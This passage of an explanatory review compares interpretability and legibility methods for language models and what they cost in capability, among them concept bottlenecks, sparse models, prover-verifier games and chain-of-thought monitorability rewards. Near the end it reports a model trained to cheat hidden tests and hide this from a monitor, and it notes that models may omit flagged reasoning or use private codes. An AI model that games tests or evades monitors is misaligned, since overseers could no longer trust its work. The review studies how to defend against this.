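The readability test is also lenient. An operand that is 0 on 90% of tokens and 0.2 on the rest has a variance of 0.0036 and passes, although it never comes close to the value for "present". Oskin reports that operands typically settle just above the variance threshold, so the readable share can swing by tens of percentage points between checkpoints. Because the variance floor trains the model directly on half of the test, passing it is weaker evidence that people can understand the units. Only 38.7% of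 the feed-forward units had an output that corresponded to a nameable category of words. The share was 65.3% when a separately fitted translation was used to decode each layer.

There is better evidence that the units are useful for editing. Oskin changed the output weights of individual units to promote a chosen word, and measured how much this disturbed predictions where the unit was inactive. For edits of equal strength, the disturbance was 52 to 184 times smaller than in a conventional model when the units were in the upper half of the network, but only 1.4 times smaller when they were in the lowest three layers.

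A further penalty on correlations between operands made concepts easier to edit. Without it, changing one concept meant editing a group of typically 562 units that fired together. With the strongest version of the penalty, editing a single unit was enough. LAMBADA perplexity also improved slightly, from 143 to 133, but the share of operands that passed the readability test fell from 78% to 62%.

### Comparison with a conventional model

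Oskin describes the July models as on par in quality with a conventional transformer. The other two papers report the conventional model's results after one pass through the training text. *Legible-by-Construction* gives a LAMBADA perplexity of 109.4, and the June paper gives a development perplexity of 19.00. All the models have about 125 million parameters.

| Model | LAMBADA perplexity | Excess over conventional |
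| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 109.4 | |
| Bounded units, no penalty on feed-forward operands | 153 | 40% |
| With crispness penalty | 240 | 119% |
| With crispness penalty and variance floor | 144 | 32% |
| Learned mixture | 143 | 31% |

The July models matched the conventional one on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The repaired model scored 81.9%, the learned mixture 80.9% and the conventional model 80.7%. But the July models were worse at predicting text. The repaired model's development perplexity was 6% higher than the conventional model's, and the learned mixture got 23.2% of LAMBADA questions right, compared with 25.4% for the conventional model. I would call the July models modestly worse overall.

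Most of the original performance loss came from a badly specified objective. The variance floor removed about three quarters of the excess perplexity on both LAMBADA and development text, with the crispness penalty at the same weight. The collapsed model was both less capable and less readable than the repaired one, so it provides no evidence about a trade-off between capability and readability. Someone who compared only the conventional and collapsed models would have wrongly blamed the whole difference on readability. A developer who sees a large alignment tax should first check whether the model can satisfy the auxiliary loss without becoming more transparent.

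The crispness penalty on the feed-forward operands probably explains little of the remaining gap, since the model without it had a perplexity of 153, slightly worse than the repaired model's. The bounded units are a more likely cause. According to the June paper, A · B and A · (1 − B) add up to A, so the two outputs provide one independent feature and one product. Two ordinary units with the same number of parameters provide two independent features, which may be more useful for predicting text.

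One pass through the data may also understate the harm to the main task. *Legible-by-Construction* includes models trained with the crispness penalty and with a quarter or half of their feed-forward units bounded. After one pass, their LAMBADA perplexities were 115.7 and 109.9, close to the conventional model's 109.4. After a second pass, they were 98.2 and 94.6, while the conventional model had reached 78.1. The bias argument predicts a growing gap when an auxiliary loss moves the ideal solution, but the bounded units could also have caused it.

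Results for bounded units were better in the September follow-up. Oskin trained eight models with two-operand units like those in the July models. All eight trained successfully, with perplexities between 19.23 and 19.43, compared with 19.00 to 19.65 for the five conventional models that trained successfully. At this size, bounded units don't have to make text prediction measurably worse.

In the same paper, Oskin tested whether the crispness penalty is necessary by training simpler units, each with a single bounded value, with and without it. Oskin judged the two versions equivalent in quality and readability, measuring readability by how well a unit's incoming weights identify the tokens that activate it most strongly. After correcting for chance, agreement on the top eight tokens was 78% for bounded units and 59% for conventional ones. On the top 256, it was 82% for bounded units and below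 chance for conventional ones. In these models, bounding the units made them easier to read, and the auxiliary penalty added no noticeable benefit.

### Training alongside sparse autoencoders

Another approach is to let individual units keep their mixed meanings but train the model so that a sparse autoencoder can separate those meanings more easily. Researchers tried this with a very small, four-layer language model that learned to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. They attached an autoencoder before and after every layer and added two terms to the main loss, one for how badly the autoencoders reconstructed the activations and one for how many features they used.

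As with self-prediction, the model can trivially lower the reconstruction error by shrinking its activations. To prevent this, the researchers divided the error by the size of the activations, so shrinking them all by the same factor no longer helps.

After training, they discarded the autoencoders and fitted new ones to both this model and an ordinary one. This was a fairer test than keeping the originals, which had been trained alongside the model. Across ten such pairs of models, the new autoencoders usually captured the activations of the jointly trained model better than those of the ordinary one for the same number of features, although the improvement was unreliable at the third layer.

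The main loss was slightly lower with the autoencoders than without them, for the same number of steps and the same learning rate. The researchers suggest that the extra loss terms reduced overfitting, which is plausible because the model, unlike most large ones, went through a small dataset several times. The comparison does not count the autoencoders' extra compute. The researchers warn that weighting the extra terms too heavily starts to harm the model's predictions.

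## Concept supervision and the effect of model size

The experiments with readable units used small models, and people had to work out afterwards what each unit meant. Concept supervision fixes the meanings in advance and trains the model to match them. In small classifiers, how much this hurts main-task performance depends largely on whether the model has to predict the answer from the named concepts alone. In language models, it is unclear from the evidence so far whether the harm grows with model size.

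### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out the standard design. One part of the network, g, maps an input x to estimates of named concepts. Another part, f, sees only those estimates and predicts the answer. Joint training minimizes

L = L_answer(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σ L_concept(g_j(x), c_j)

where y is the correct answer, c_j is the label for concept j, and the sum runs over all concepts. A person can change an estimate, such as "bone spur present" in a knee x-ray, and see how the answer changes.

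The team compared joint training with two alternatives. Sequential training fits g to the concept labels alone, then trains f on g's estimates. Independent training instead trains f on the true concept labels, so f receives g's mistakes as input only when the model is in use. The two tasks were recognizing 200 bird species using 112 attributes and grading arthritis in x-rays using ten clinical concepts.

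| Network | Bird error (%) | X-ray grading error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 17.5 | 0.441 |
| Concepts as an auxiliary loss, no bottleneck | 16.2 | 0.425 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 0.418 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3 | 0.418 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0 | 0.435 |

On the bird images, using the concept labels in an auxiliary loss lowered the error, but using the same labels in a bottleneck raised it. The harm therefore came from making the model predict from the concepts alone, not from teaching it the concepts. On the x-rays, none of the bottleneck models did worse than the ordinary network, probably because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade.

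The network without a bottleneck was the most accurate on birds, but it is less transparent. It predicts the concepts and the answer separately, so correcting a concept doesn't change the answer.

### Incomplete concepts and leakage

A bottleneck lowers accuracy when the concepts leave out something the answer depends on. If two equally common bird species share every named attribute, f can do no better than chance at distinguishing them, even with perfect concept estimates, and its average loss on photographs of the two species is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Accuracy can also fall when the concepts are complete but hard to learn. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the lower performance of some bottleneck models to the many concepts that rarely appear in the training data.

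Joint training lets the network compensate for missing concepts because its concept estimates are probabilities. It could give "black wings" a probability of 0.95 for one of the two species and 0.99 for the other. Both estimates are correct, but f can learn to use the difference to tell the species apart. Compared with giving both species 0.99, this raises the average concept loss from 0.010 to 0.031. At λ = 0.01, the weight Koh and colleagues used for birds, the total loss rises by only 0.0002 from this change, while the answer loss could fall by up to 0.69.

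Researchers use the term leakage when a concept estimate carries information that its name doesn't describe. Leakage makes the explanation misleading even though the model's predictions are accurate. A person who reads "black wings" can't see what separates the species, and correcting the estimate to exactly 1 removes the information f was using. Concept accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, since both estimates count as correct.

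On the bird data, joint training removed about two thirds of the extra error that sequential training caused, and its concept error was slightly lower (3.1% against 3.4%). Better concepts, leakage, or both could explain these figures. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meanings but tends to be less accurate, while sequential training reduces leakage because the answer loss never reaches g.

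*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* adds a third loss that trains f on the true concepts as well as the estimated ones. This prepares f for the values it will receive when a person corrects every concept.

Developers can also add a channel of unnamed concepts for information the named ones leave out. The named concepts are then less likely to carry hidden information, but the model's answers may depend mainly on the unnamed channel. A direct path from input to answer also makes corrections to concepts harder to interpret, because the rest of the network can still use the old information.

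### Guide Labs' concept module

Guide Labs, a company that sells this approach, has applied it to language models. Its August 2026 report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes a concept module placed between a model's transformer layers and its output layer. At each position in the text, the model goes through these steps:

1. The transformer layers produce a list of activations, h.
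2. A small network estimates the probability of each of 33,732 named concepts. Each concept has a learned direction, and the model adds up the directions, weighted by the probabilities, to get k.
3. Another small network does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which gives u.
4. The model computes the residual r = h − k − u, the part that neither set of concepts captures.
5. The output layer receives k + u + r and gives every possible token a score.

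Because the output layer is linear, each token's score splits exactly into contributions from individual concepts and the residual. Training adds three auxiliary losses to the text-prediction loss, each with a weight of 1:

- **Concept loss.** A separate model labels passages of roughly 150 to 256 tokens with the concepts they contain, but not with where each concept appears. The loss therefore combines the probabilities p at the positions being predicted into 1 − Π(1 − p), the probability that the concept appears at least once. Two positions with p = 0.5 give 0.75. The loss compares this number with the label.
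- **Reconstruction loss.** This trains u to match what remains of h after subtracting the directions of the labelled concepts, which should make the residual small.
- **Independence loss.** This penalizes correlation between k and u, so that the unnamed concepts don't duplicate the named ones.

Of the three auxiliary losses, only the concept loss sends a gradient into the transformer layers during pretraining, where it could interfere with text prediction. The reconstruction and independence losses update only the network for unnamed concepts. The concept loss probably has a weak effect because it is averaged over all 33,732 concepts. Giving a concept that is present a probability of only 0.01 adds just 0.00014 to the average. In Steerling-8B, the company's largest model, the concept loss was about 0.002, compared with a text loss of 2.72, though a small loss can still have a large gradient.

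The text loss can also cause leakage by pushing extra information into the concept probabilities. To limit this, Guide Labs replaces the predicted concepts with the labelled ones, always at first and later half of the time. In a test with about 1.5 billion parameters, phasing out the substitution during pretraining did not affect text prediction. But the concepts' average score for how well their names matched the words they promote levelled off near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when substitution continued.

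### How much of a prediction uses the concepts

The residual makes this module much less restrictive than a true bottleneck. Since r is h − k − u, the sum k + u + r equals h, so the output layer receives the same activations as it would without the module. Training encourages the model to use the concepts by randomly dropping part of the residual and substituting labelled concepts for predicted ones.

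Guide Labs also tested a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without the residual. Its text loss was higher throughout training, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. The company kept the residual for this reason. Its scaling results therefore come from a model with this side channel and don't show how much a strict bottleneck would hurt performance.

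Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, puts the concept module's share of token-level contributions at over 84%, and the August report gives 87.6% after further training. The report calculates its figure by adding the absolute contributions of k and u to a token's score, then dividing by the total for k, u and r. This counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so a high share doesn't mean that a person can name what drives the prediction.

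Contributions that cancel each other also inflate the share. If k adds 10 to a token's score, u subtracts 10 and r adds 2, the concepts' share is 20/22, or 91%, although they have no net effect on the score.

### Whether the cost is a fixed offset

To measure how much the concept module raises loss at different model sizes, Guide Labs trained four families of models. Two used next-token prediction, one with the module and one without. The other two were diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens, again with and without the module. For each family, the team set four compute budgets and trained four to six sizes of model at each, giving smaller models more text so that total compute stayed about the same. They then fitted a curve to the results to find the best size and the lowest loss for each budget.

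They then fitted two power laws. The best size grows as C^a and the lowest loss changes as C^b, where C is compute.

| Model type | Size exponent a, without → with module | Loss exponent b, without → with module |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token | 0.528 → 0.621 | −0.060 → −0.070 |
| Diffusion | 0.632 → 0.686 | −0.053 → −0.072 |

The size exponent determines how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more text. With ten times the compute, the best next-token model becomes 3.4 times as large without the module and 4.2 times as large with it. The size exponent alone doesn't show how much the module reduces performance. The loss exponent is relevant to that because it determines how quickly extra compute lowers the loss.

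Guide Labs has used "fixed" for two different findings. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) plotted loss against compute on logarithmic scales for three model sizes and reported nearly parallel lines. The module shifted the line slightly upwards, which amounts to multiplying the loss by a constant. In the August 2026 report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the "fixed offset" is a change in the exponents. The fitted slopes differ, and their 90% confidence intervals don't overlap for either type of model, although the company's web summary of the report describes "the same slope and a small constant gap".

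A fixed difference in the loss exponent makes the gap in loss change with scale. Suppose a model with the module has 5% higher loss at a budget of 10^19 operations. The table shows how this gap would change with scale under three assumptions.

| Loss exponent with the module | 10^19 | 10^20 | 10^22 | 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same (constant multiplier) | +5.0% | +5.0% | +5.0% | +5.0% |
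| 0.010 closer to zero | +5.0% | +7.4% | +12.5% | +20.6% |
| 0.010 further from zero | +5.0% | +2.6% | −2.0% | −8.5% |

In the fits, the loss falls faster with the module than without it. If it fell more slowly, even a small difference in the exponent would grow into a serious disadvantage. The bottom row uses the fitted difference for next-token models, and the difference for diffusion models is almost twice as large. Taken literally, the fits predict that models with the module will eventually beat ordinary ones.

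Guide Labs doesn't make that prediction and thinks the fitted slopes are probably too steep. It used the same concept library at every size, so the concept module made up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B. The oversized module raises the loss of the smallest models, which makes the loss appear to fall faster as models grow. Without this bias, the gap might be constant or grow, and the experiments can't show which.

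The report plots the lowest loss at each budget but doesn't tabulate it, so the exact gap at each scale isn't available. The models with and without the module can be compared at only three budgets, over about a tenfold range. The ordinary families used budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 operations, and the families with the module used 10^19 to 3.09 × 10^20. Both used 10^19 and 3 × 10^19, and their budgets nearly match at 10^20. All the listed budgets together span a factor of about 50, though Guide Labs describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude.

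Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10^22 operations, about 250 times the largest compute budget in the sweep. Its loss was 2.72, much worse than the 2.25 that a simple power law predicted. A fit that included a floor, below which the loss can't fall no matter how much compute is used, predicted 2.61. This second fit forecasts reasonably well how models with the module improve, but it doesn't show how much the module raises the loss, because Guide Labs didn't train an ordinary model of the same size on the same data.

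The fitted loss floors are another reason for caution. Adding the module lowered the estimated floor from 1.86 to 1.19 for next-token models and from 2.66 to 1.94 for diffusion models. The floor should mostly reflect how unpredictable the text is, which a concept module can't change. The confidence intervals are wide enough to overlap, so the budgets probably cover too narrow a range to show where the losses level off.

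### Whether the concepts become clearer with size

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, in the same models, all four of its measures of the benefit improved with compute. Larger models were better at detecting labelled concepts and at keeping named and unnamed concepts separate. More training text mainly improved the match between a concept's name and the words it promotes. The share of predictions attributed to the module depended on both model size and the amount of training text.

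Whether Steerling-8B did better or worse than expected on the independence loss depends on which fit is used for the prediction. A lower loss means less overlap between named and unnamed concepts. A fit based on compute alone predicted 2.16, and the actual value was 1.55, which Guide Labs presents as better than expected. A fit that treated model size and training text separately explained the smaller models better and predicted 0.62, so by that standard the concepts overlap much more than expected.

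We also can't tell how well the model recognizes concepts from its concept loss of 0.002 without knowing the average number of labels per passage. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same low probability would score about 0.0027 if a typical passage had ten labels, and about 0.0015 if it had five.

### Steerling-8B and its peers

Steerling-8B is a diffusion model that Guide Labs trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average score on seven tests is 51.6, about 11% below the average of six open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The last column below leaves out the two mathematics tests.

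| Model | Seven tests | Without mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 |

Steerling-8B beats Llama 2 and DeepSeek overall only because of its mathematics scores, which depend heavily on the training data. After the main run, Guide Labs trained the model on another 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code, and its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 14.0% to 44.4%.

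Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses also have little to do with transparency. Its scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell during the second half of pretraining, and Guide Labs traced this to masking too much of the text. LLaDA, the other diffusion model in the table, scored ten points higher overall.

The gap was wider after training to follow instructions. On a different set of six tests, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6, which is 26% lower than the 45.4 averaged by five instruction-trained peers. The models' instruction training also differed, so this comparison is no better a measure of how much the module hurts performance. But the 11% gap doesn't hold for instruction-trained models, the kind people would normally use.

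A smaller experiment in the report tests two auxiliary losses more fairly. Guide Labs wanted users to be able to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its activations. One new loss trained the module to recognize the added concept, and another trained the output to favour words that express it. The team trained the same checkpoint for another 10 billion tokens with and without these losses. Scores on five general tests changed by between −1.6 and +1.4 points, with no consistent gain or loss, while a combined score for steering and text quality rose from 1.09 to 1.19 out of 2. At this scale, the losses made the model easier to steer without clearly harming its other abilities.

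### Weight-sparse transformers

The weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described in November 2025 take the opposite approach. They use no concept labels or auxiliary loss, but most of their weights are set to zero, which is a strict constraint with no side channel. They require an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models, a far larger overhead.

The team wrote 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of units and connections that could do the task alone. At equal text-prediction loss, circuits in the sparse models were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models. One circuit for closing strings had 12 units and nine connections. Disabling the few units in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task,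 which shows that the model depended on them.

The trade-off between circuit size and text prediction improved as models got larger. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size gave smaller circuits but worse text prediction. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and prediction better, because there were more possible connections to choose from and each unit needed fewer of them.

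This comparison is between sparse models of different sizes, so it doesn't show that sparse models catch up with ordinary ones at equal compute. Widening a sparse model takes more compute even if the number of nonzero weights stays the same, because training still calculates gradients for the weights set to zero. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They expect sparse models will probably never match the efficiency of ordinary ones.

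Later work does more to strengthen the evidence that weight sparsity aids interpretability than to change the estimate of how much it hurts performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The tests used one of the OpenAI coding models, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and an ordinary model with 70 million parameters.

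Gao and colleagues also tried to avoid the performance cost by leaving an ordinary model unchanged and training a sparse model to mirror it. Learned translations connected the two models' activations at every layer. When the team changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second edit had a weaker effect, making the ordinary model more likely to put a colon after "return True", where a newline belongs.

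## Rewarding answers and reasoning that others can follow

Concept modules and sparse weights make a language model's internals easier to inspect, but most people who check a model's work see only the text it writes. Developers can shape that text directly with reinforcement learning. The model writes complete solutions, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring solutions more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, it doesn't reward solutions that other people can follow. Rewarding legibility as well lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points in one experiment and by almost nothing in some others, but the evidence that people can check the results is weaker for the methods that lost almost no accuracy.

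### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a large model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the work, reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimized ones. The effect was largest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, which are the ones that most need checking.

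To keep the solutions readable, the team trained the large model, the prover, to convince a verifier that had used about a thousandth of its pretraining compute. Unlike process supervision, which marks each step of a solution, the method needs only the correct final answers. Each round has two phases:

1. **Train the verifier.** The team collects solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct. A fresh verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones to the same problem.
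2. **Train the prover.** The prompt assigns the prover the helpful or the sneaky role at random. The prover earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, provided that they are correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one.

The sneaky role exposes the verifier's weaknesses. Once the prover finds a kind of wrong solution that the verifier accepts, examples of it go into the next verifier's training data, and that kind of solution stops working. Without this pressure, the helpful prover might raise its score with superficial features unrelated to sound reasoning.

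The prover writes several solutions to each problem, and the team subtracts their average verifier score from each solution's score to get V′. A solution with V′ of zero or less gets a reward of −1, whether or not it is correct. A solution with V′ above zero gets V′ if it suits the role and −V′ if it doesn't. The team also tried a reward that puts correctness first, which gives the verifier's score to every solution that suits the role and −2 to the rest. The table applies both rules to four solutions in the helpful role, with made-up scores that average zero.

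| Solution | Verifier score | Reward used in the main experiment | Reward that puts correctness first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −2 |

Under the main rule, the correct but unconvincing solution earns less than the fairly convincing wrong one. The rule can therefore steer the prover away from a method that works but the verifier can't follow, which is one way requiring legibility can lower accuracy.

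Training went worse with the rule that puts correctness first, though that rule might seem safer. The team attributes this to the helpful and sneaky provers quickly adopting different styles, which let the verifier recognize the role without finding the mistake. Under this rule, a very small classifier could tell the two provers apart throughout training. Under the main rule, it could do so in early rounds but did no better than chance by the last. The team didn't tune both rules equally, so better settings might have made the correctness-first rule work.

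The verifier's size also mattered. Training behaved similarly when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's compute. With 1/10,000, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because such a verifier can follow reasoning that people can't, or because a prover of the same size can predict the verifier's mistakes.

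### The size of the legibility tax

The team tested legibility by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. Every contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each model, and the study collected nearly 16,000 judgements. The table combines these results with two published descriptions of the models' accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports 80% accuracy after training on correctness alone and 60% after the game. OpenAI says the game improved accuracy half as much as correctness training did, which implies a starting accuracy of roughly 40%.

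| Training | Model accuracy | How well people judged the solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | About 40% | Reliably |
| Correct answers only | About 80% | Nearly twice as many errors as on less optimized solutions |
| Prover-verifier game, helpful role | About 60% | About as well as for the starting model |

The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses because its training rewards solutions that are both correct and easy to check. Here it is about 20 percentage points. The game still improved accuracy substantially over the starting model, without making the solutions harder to judge.

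The 20-point gap probably overstates how much accuracy a model must lose to become legible. One network served as both the helpful prover and the prover trained to write wrong solutions. The helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round, possibly because practice at writing wrong solutions affected the shared parameters. Kirchner and colleagues also note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were easier to read, which would have narrowed the gap.

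The evidence on deliberate deception is less encouraging. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to fool the verifier, but people became worse at spotting the errors in its solutions. The finding about people comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could explain their decline, although practice should have made them better. If the decline is real, making a verifier harder to fool doesn't guarantee that people will also be harder to fool.

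### Translating a finished solution

In their decoupled game, Kim and Lee train the solver for accuracy alone. The translator rewrites the solver's finished solutions and is rewarded for keeping the final answer and convincing a small verifier. As in the original game, a sneaky version tries to make wrong answers convincing. It receives the correct answer so that it can avoid giving it.

The solver and translator used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 school math problems.

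| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Untrained Llama 2 model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver's solutions after translation | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in an ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, changing about two answers in the whole test. A system that copies its answers from a fixed solver should have almost no legibility tax, and this result confirms that the copying worked.

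The comparison with the ordinary game is less informative. Kim and Lee's prover in that game kept only about 27% of the solver's gain over the untrained model, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' prover kept half. Kim and Lee suggest that theirs may have suffered because it had to write a checkable proof without reasoning first. Much of the apparent benefit of translation could therefore come from letting the system work out the answer in a separate step.

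The evidence that the translations are easier to check is weak. In the second round, the sneaky translator took longer to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, which suggests the verifier had become more robust. The translations also became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could judge them more accurately.

The reward also somewhat encourages the translator to defend wrong answers. It scales the verifier scores of four translations of each solution to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then compares them. A translation that keeps the solver's answer but scores below average gets −2. One that scores above average gets its score if the solver was right, and minus its score if the solver was wrong. With only four translations, no scaled score can exceed about 1.7, so an above-average translation always earns more than a below-average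 one, even when the solver is wrong.

A translation can show that an answer is right without showing how the model found it. This may not matter for a mathematical proof, because its validity doesn't depend on how it was found. But a model might recommend a medical treatment because of an irrelevant detail in the patient's record. A translator could write a sound medical argument for the same treatment without revealing the detail's influence, and the model's next recommendation based on that detail might be wrong. Translation therefore helps people check individual answers but is much less useful for detecting hidden objectives or recurring flaws in a model's reasoning.

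### Sharing the writing with a weaker model

Tandem training keeps the reasoning behind an answer legible (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025, *Tandem Training for Language Models*). A strong "senior" model and a frozen, weaker "junior" model write each solution together, and after every word a coin toss decides which of them writes the next one. The senior is rewarded only if the final answer is correct, so it does better when it writes text that the junior can continue without going wrong. After training, the senior works alone.

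This approach has no separate legibility reward or auxiliary weight. The share of words the junior writes plays a similar role, since more handoffs put more pressure on the senior to adapt.

The senior was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. It had learned to repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets. The junior, an ordinary Llama 2 chat model, didn't use this notation. Alone, the senior solved 39% of the test problems and the junior 24%. Within 20 training updates, the share of the senior's solutions containing the notation fell from 99% to 0%. The senior's accuracy fell to 33% and later settled at around 30%.

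Most of this loss may be unrelated to legibility. When the team trained the senior in the same way on solutions it wrote alone, accuracy also fell, from 40% to 34%, while the notation remained in 99% of solutions. The team attributes this drop to the training method discarding failed solutions, which left the model to learn mainly from easy problems.

The team then changed the method so that the senior also learned from failures and gave less weight to the junior's words. Accuracy stayed at around 40%, and the notation still disappeared. The fair baseline would be a senior trained alone with the improved method, which might have scored well above 40%. The paper doesn't report that comparison, so training for legibility may still have reduced accuracy.

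The gain in legibility is also modest. Dropping an unfamiliar notation is a small part of making reasoning easy to follow, and the test involved no people. Imitation could explain some of the change, because the main experiments trained the senior on the junior's words as well as its own. The improved version still gave the junior's words a fifth of the weight.

When the junior wrote in another language, the senior switched to that language, usually within 50 updates. With a French-speaking junior, the senior's accuracy settled between 22% and 24% under the original method and stayed above 30% under the improved one. A weak junior can evidently lower the senior's accuracy, so a developer who wants text that people can read has to choose a junior that resembles those readers in the relevant ways.

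### Rewarding a consistent language

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a simpler reward when it trained its reasoning model R1. An earlier version, R1-Zero, had learned to reason from rewards for giving correct answers and following a fixed output format, but it often mixed languages within one chain of reasoning. For R1, the company added a language-consistency reward equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language.

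DeepSeek tested this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. Performance with the reward was about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in programming. DeepSeek accepted the small loss because the reasoning was easier to read.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. When they prevented a model from switching between Chinese and English while it solved mathematics problems, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, which suggests that switching helped it solve them. However, they restricted a model that had already been trained, whereas DeepSeek applied its language reward during training. A model trained with the restriction can learn to adapt to it, so the loss from a language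 reward is probably smaller.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Text in plain English can still give little information about what the model will do. This matters for chain-of-thought monitors, which are models that check another model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Strong training pressure on reasoning text can make it less informative, for example by teaching a model to leave out whatever a monitor would flag.

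Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proposed a reward for reasoning that helps to predict the output. The model writes several pairs of reasoning z and output o for the same prompt x. The reward for a pair is

r = (1/|o|) · [log p(o | x, z) − log(average of p(o | x, z_k) over all the reasoning samples z_k)]

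where p is the probability that the model gives to the output and |o| is the output's length in tokens. Suppose that an output of one token has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of three other samples. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8/0.275) ≈ 1.07. If the output has probability 0.8 after every sample, the reward is zero, because reading this particular reasoning tells a monitor nothing extra.

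The reward needs no labels for good or bad behaviour, and it doesn't train the model against a particular monitor. But it can't guarantee useful reasoning, because the model could state its output in a private code or copy the output into the reasoning without explaining it. The team didn't see such copying in its experiments.

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, a later paper by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), added two safeguards. The reward concentrates on the least informative reasoning, and a constraint limits how much the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning can change. The constraint discourages the model from giving familiar words new, private meanings.

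The paper first uses the method to repair GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, after it had been trained to reason more briefly. Another model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. On a set of difficult science questions, the brevity training had lowered the average rating from 3.79 to 3.48. The repair recovered 56% of that loss, a gain of only about 0.2 points, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction. The paper reports that task performance stayed the same or improved on general-knowledge and mathematics tests.

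A programming experiment provides stronger evidence because it includes a control objective. The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass the tests it could see, often with code that failed hidden tests, and to conceal this from a monitor. The monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After training with the informativeness reward and the constraint, it caught 37.4%, and false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. After training without the constraint, it caught 54.5% but raised false alarms on 20.1% of honest solutions.

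The control rewarded the model simply for writing more. Its reasoning was almost the same average length (233 tokens against 237), but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. The benefit therefore came mostly from the content of the reasoning. The version with the constraint also produced the highest share of programs that passed the hidden tests, 48.6%. But the starting model had learned to cheat, so some of this gain may come from undoing that training. The result doesn't show that the reward would make a model more capable if it hadn't learned to cheat.

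### The monitorability tax

Developers can also make reasoning easier to monitor by choosing a different model, without any extra training. Monitorability, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it, is how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.)

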